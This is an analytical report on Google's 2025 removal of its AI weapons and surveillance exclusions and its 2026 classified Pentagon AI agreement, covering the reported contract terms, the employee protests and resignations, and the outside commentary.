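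The narrow reading has a reasonable defence. Power companies supply electricity to arms factories without becoming arms makers, and a rule that made Google responsible for everything on its servers would probably have kept it out of military computing. Pichai had not promised such a rule in 2018. But on this reading the pledge covered little beyond systems that Google designed or adapted for use as weapons, so it ruled out less as the Pentagon bought more general tools and built its own applications with them.

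### The revision of 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that no longer listed applications it would not pursue. According to Google's *AI responsibility update* (2025), the new text emphasised "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress". The table compares the four deleted exclusions with the nearest new wording, which the Office of Senator Markey quoted in its letter of protest.

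| Subject | 2018 AI Principles | From 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Excluded, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | "Rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to reduce harmful outcomes |
| Weapons | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violated internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if a technology's purpose contravened their widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles |

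The 2018 list named things Google would not build, so an AI weapon would have broken the rules however carefully Google tested it. The new wording describes how Google will build things, so careful testing and human oversight might be enough to make such a weapon acceptable.

Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI* (2025), a blog post by James Manyika, its senior vice president in charge of research, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The post did not mention the deleted exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

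One reason Manyika and Hassabis gave was that AI had gone since 2018 from a niche research topic to a "general-purpose technology" that billions of people used and countless organisations built on. This fairly describes the difficulty Google had with JWCC, where a rule about purpose gave little guidance. But the weapons pledge had never ruled out general-purpose tools as a class. Google could have explained how it would treat such tools and still refused to build weapons.

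They also pointed to a "global competition" for leadership in AI and an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". This is a stronger reason for dropping the weapons pledge in particular, because a company that wants democracies to stay ahead may not want to withhold its best technology from their armed forces. It does not explain why Google also dropped its exclusion of technologies whose purpose contravenes international law, which democracies profess to uphold. It also does not explain why the deletion applied to every customer, not only to democratic governments.

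In Defense One's *What Google's return to defense AI means*, a person familiar with Google's decision called the revision a long-overdue correction to an "overcorrection". The person said the "business landscape" had completely changed since 2018 and that it was time to "turn the page on Maven once-and-for-all".

A year later, Google's *AI responsibility update* (2026) described the revision simply as reflecting the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

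### Walker's defence of the change

Walker defended the revision at an all-staff meeting on 12 February 2025, after employees had submitted 93 questions about it. He told them that the "strict prohibitions" in the earlier principles fitted poorly with the discussions now taking place. The number of questions suggests real concern, but it cannot be compared with the almost 1,000 votes that employees cast for a single question in 2021.

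In 2019, Walker said Google was staying out of weapons because the technology was new and the company's experience was limited, which were reasons to wait. In 2025, he objected to firm prohibitions themselves, an objection that would apply however mature the technology was and however much Google knew about weapons.

Walker's views may have changed less than Google's rules did. At the 2019 conference he praised the Defense Innovation Board for devoting most of its report to process. The 2025 wording on harm and human rights is also mostly about process: testing, monitoring, oversight and due diligence.

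Still, a poor fit with current discussions is a weak reason to give up a public commitment. Companies make such commitments partly so that they will hold when they become inconvenient. Walker could have made a better argument by saying that the old rules produced bad results in particular cases. He may have had some in mind, but he did not identify any in his remark about "strict prohibitions".

### Reactions

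EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to honour the old ones. The angriest response came from No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. The group's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) said that executives had conceded the 2018 exclusions to workers after Maven and had now betrayed them. The group saw money as the motive, stating that the Defense Department accounted for 90 percent of the value of US government contracts involving AI. That figure shows that Google had a strong commercial incentive, but not that the incentive determined its decision.

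The group also asked whether Google would now start "openly making custom AI for militaries", beyond providing its basic technologies. This was probably the most important practical question about the revision. According to the group, Google had continued with Nimbus while the weapons pledge was in force, so the pledge had done little to limit general cloud services. Its removal mattered most for systems that Google might design for military customers, which would involve its engineers more directly.

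The statement called on workers to organise against military contracts. It also said that Google had fired 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus, so employees knew that they could lose their jobs for protesting.

Three senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February 2025, complaining that the blog post gave no guidance on what Google "will or will not develop". They requested written answers by 7 March, though a letter from individual senators does not oblige a company to answer. They asked why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing or had deployed anything that could be considered a weapon. They also asked Google to consult workers, outside experts and affected communities before pursuing any AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Such consultation would have given people outside Google's management a part in its decisions,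 which the 2018 principles had never done.

Gregory Allen, who directed the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the change. "This is a fabulous decision and one that Google should have made years ago," he told Defense One. "Helping to protect America is ethical." Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, agreed that supporting national security is arguably the ethical thing to do. He thought the original ban had probably been "overly zealous".

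The 2018 principles had allowed Google to help protect the United States in many ways, as the DIU contracts and JWCC show. Allen's argument therefore supports the deletion only if it extends to weapons. It can, because if a country may defend itself by force, someone has to make its weapons, and a capable company that refuses may leave its soldiers worse equipped. But the argument does not show that Google should have no published limits on which weapons it builds and for whom, so opponents could accept it and still want such limits.

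Defense One concluded that the Pentagon, not any single company, had to be the main regulator of how the US military uses AI in combat. A democratic government has a better claim to set those rules than a supplier does, but this arrangement leaves the Pentagon to supervise itself. Defense One considered it an open question whether the department's own AI ethics principles would change under the new administration. Without the weapons pledge, Google would have to put any further limits it wanted on the Pentagon's use of its AI into a contract. The two signed a new contract in July 2025.

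## The 2026 agreement on classified military use

### From prototypes to classified networks

The July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's digital and AI office announced it on 14 July, alongside awards of the same size to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The announcement gave few details, but a lawsuit won the release of over 400 pages on the four companies' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead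 seminars on deploying it responsibly. Unlike the projects Kent Walker had listed in 2019, the new contract explicitly covered combat, although a prototype for "warfighting" could be a planning tool rather than a weapon.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for unclassified work that ran on Google's Gemini model. Google added AI agents in March 2026 for a workforce of three million, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The Pentagon, by then renamed the War Department, reported in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months.

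Google may already have accepted broad terms for this unclassified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who campaigned internally against a classified deal, cited press reports in February that Google had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and removed some restrictions on the model. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) also describes a Pentagon memo of 9 January that gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use".

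Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and in March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies that would supply AI for classified networks.

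### The published facts and the reported terms

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the agreement. Most of its known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed that report but could not verify it (Shah, 2026, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*). The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* cites people familiar with the terms, who gave a similar account of the permitted uses and the lack of a veto, but it does not mention the duty to adjust safety filters.

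| Subject | What Google or the Pentagon has confirmed | What the press has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An amendment to the existing contract, with access through an API, a connection that lets the customer's software send requests to the model | The same |
| Permitted use | "Lawful operational use" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons | Google's statement that AI should not be used for either "without appropriate human oversight" | The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
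| Veto | No public statement | Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" |
| Safety filters | No public statement | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

The documents released to The Intercept do not show whether Google's agreement on classified use has a section on oversight. OpenAI's paperwork for classified use has a section on "System Oversight," which the government blacked out in full. The Google documents contain no such section, but the government had not yet released Google's papers on classified use.

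Congress had little more information. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. Warren (2026) complained that the department had revealed nothing about the substance of the agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

### What Google could enforce

Lawyers doubted that the reported limits would bind the Pentagon. The phrase "should not be used for" expresses a shared view of proper use, whereas "shall not" would normally create a duty. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance and that Google's did not (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). He also thought Google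 would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

If these readings are right, the agreement's effective limit is that uses must be "lawful", and the law permits a lot in both of the areas that the agreement singles out. No US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren noted. A Pentagon directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change its own directive. Legal experts told Fortune that agencies can legally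 buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance.

The government has argued that an AI company has no right to dictate national policy. This is a good argument against a veto over operations, since few people would want a supplier to halt a mission, but it is less convincing against limits agreed in advance. Turner had drafted 25 pages of such limits, which required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but thought Google could then have walked away.

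Even a binding limit would be hard for Google to police. Managers reassured employees that the Pentagon was getting "only API access", which usually means requests pass through the provider's servers, where the provider can scan them for misuse. Turner guessed that Google would instead install servers inside a military computing cluster with no connection back to the company. The guess is plausible because Google already sold the government an air-gapped cloud. Google would not see the requests or the answers under that arrangement.

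### Walker's memo

Walker defended the company's military work in a memo to staff on 28 April. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", the Financial Times reported. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships, apparently the same one, did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

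Walker reused some of his arguments from 2019. He had mentioned cybersecurity and health care then to describe the work on offer. In 2026 he cited them, along with translation for diplomats, as past classified work that served as a precedent for the new agreement. That agreement reportedly allowed any lawful use, on networks that the military also uses to plan missions and choose targets. His examples show that some classified work is benign, but Google had not limited itself to work of that kind.

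The limit Walker stated was much narrower than in 2019, when he told the conference that Google was not pursuing weapons. In the memo, he wrote that AI tools were "not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance", or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Taken literally, this permits AI in weapons that a person supervises and does not rule out surveillance abroad. Walker's reasons for caution in 2019 had been that the technology was new and Google was inexperienced, and the Financial Times' account of the memo contains no claim that either had changed.

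In 2019 Walker had contrasted competitors' large AI operations in China with Google's caution there, but in the memo he said that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". That standard loosens whenever the other labs accept looser terms.

Walker's remaining argument was that governments could already use open-source AI for national security. They could, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of the military. But the Pentagon was willing to pay up to $200 million, presumably because Gemini offered something that free software did not.

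### The letter and the resignations

The memo followed a protest letter that more than 560 employees sent to Sundar Pichai on the day Google signed, urging him to refuse classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The Next Web put the number of signatories at over 580, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and reported that a third had asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. About a thousand people had signed by early May.

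Their demand went well beyond a ban on weapons, because it would also have excluded the translation and cyber defence that Walker described. They argued that refusing all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in harmful uses. Turner thought this was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having none.

Turner had already tried other approaches. In February he collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In April he sent his draft limits to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment.

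The 2018 protests still affected Google's reputation at the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some officials feared Google might "bow out again", a doubt Walker had tried to remove in 2019.

At least four people had resigned over Google's military work by late October. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his departure in June. His complaint became the headline of Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Turner left on 9 June (Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its AI (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts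 With Military*, 2026). Liguori had stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Google's contracts with Israel.

Dean also left, in August, to launch a start-up. Turner welcomed this but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon.

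Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that protest had since become less effective because layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' bargaining position and companies now hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Technology workers had never been well organised, she said, because employers had treated them well. She added that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them.

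Employees told the BBC that their contracts prohibited them from criticising Google in public. The Pentagon also now has seven other suppliers for its classified networks, a change from 2018, so a withdrawal by Google would affect it less. After the signing, opponents inside the company lowered their aims and began to ask for more transparency and better oversight, the Financial Times reported.

### Google's replies

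Google answered the April criticism by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. The spokesperson also said Google had safe channels for employees to raise concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

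Turner and others have contrasted the agreement with Hassabis's remark that "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said this in a 2025 interview with Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, so he was defending that year's revision of the AI Principles, not the 2026 agreement. Perrigo had asked whether he had compromised on a condition of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis replied that the world had become more dangerous, and that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

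That test had never applied to the weapons pledge, which Google had deleted, so Hassabis was wrong about the part of the principles that mattered most for military work. Turner also pointed out that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it does not know about. It could still judge whether supplying the Pentagon does more good than harm overall, but that judgement about the customer would not distinguish one use from another.

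### The drone-swarm contest

Google still turns down some weapons work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the drones. Google's proposal had been among the successful ones. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, but officially cited a lack of "resourcing", as UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* also noted. A spokesperson said that Google wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

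Google left the contest more than ten weeks before it signed the classified deal, so the withdrawal was not a concession to the employees who wrote to Pichai in April. The Next Web's headline put both events on the same day, but only the news reports of them coincided.

The episode is good evidence that Google's ethics review can stop a project, as even Turner accepted, but weaker evidence that the company follows a settled rule. The contest's purpose was presumably clear when Google entered. Because Google gave no ethical reason for leaving, employees have no stated limit to hold it to next time.

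The reported terms of the April agreement might not rule out a similar use of Gemini. A commander who steers a swarm by voice could count as "appropriate human oversight", which the known wording does not define. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on a drone, but worried about the precedent the agreement set for more capable systems.
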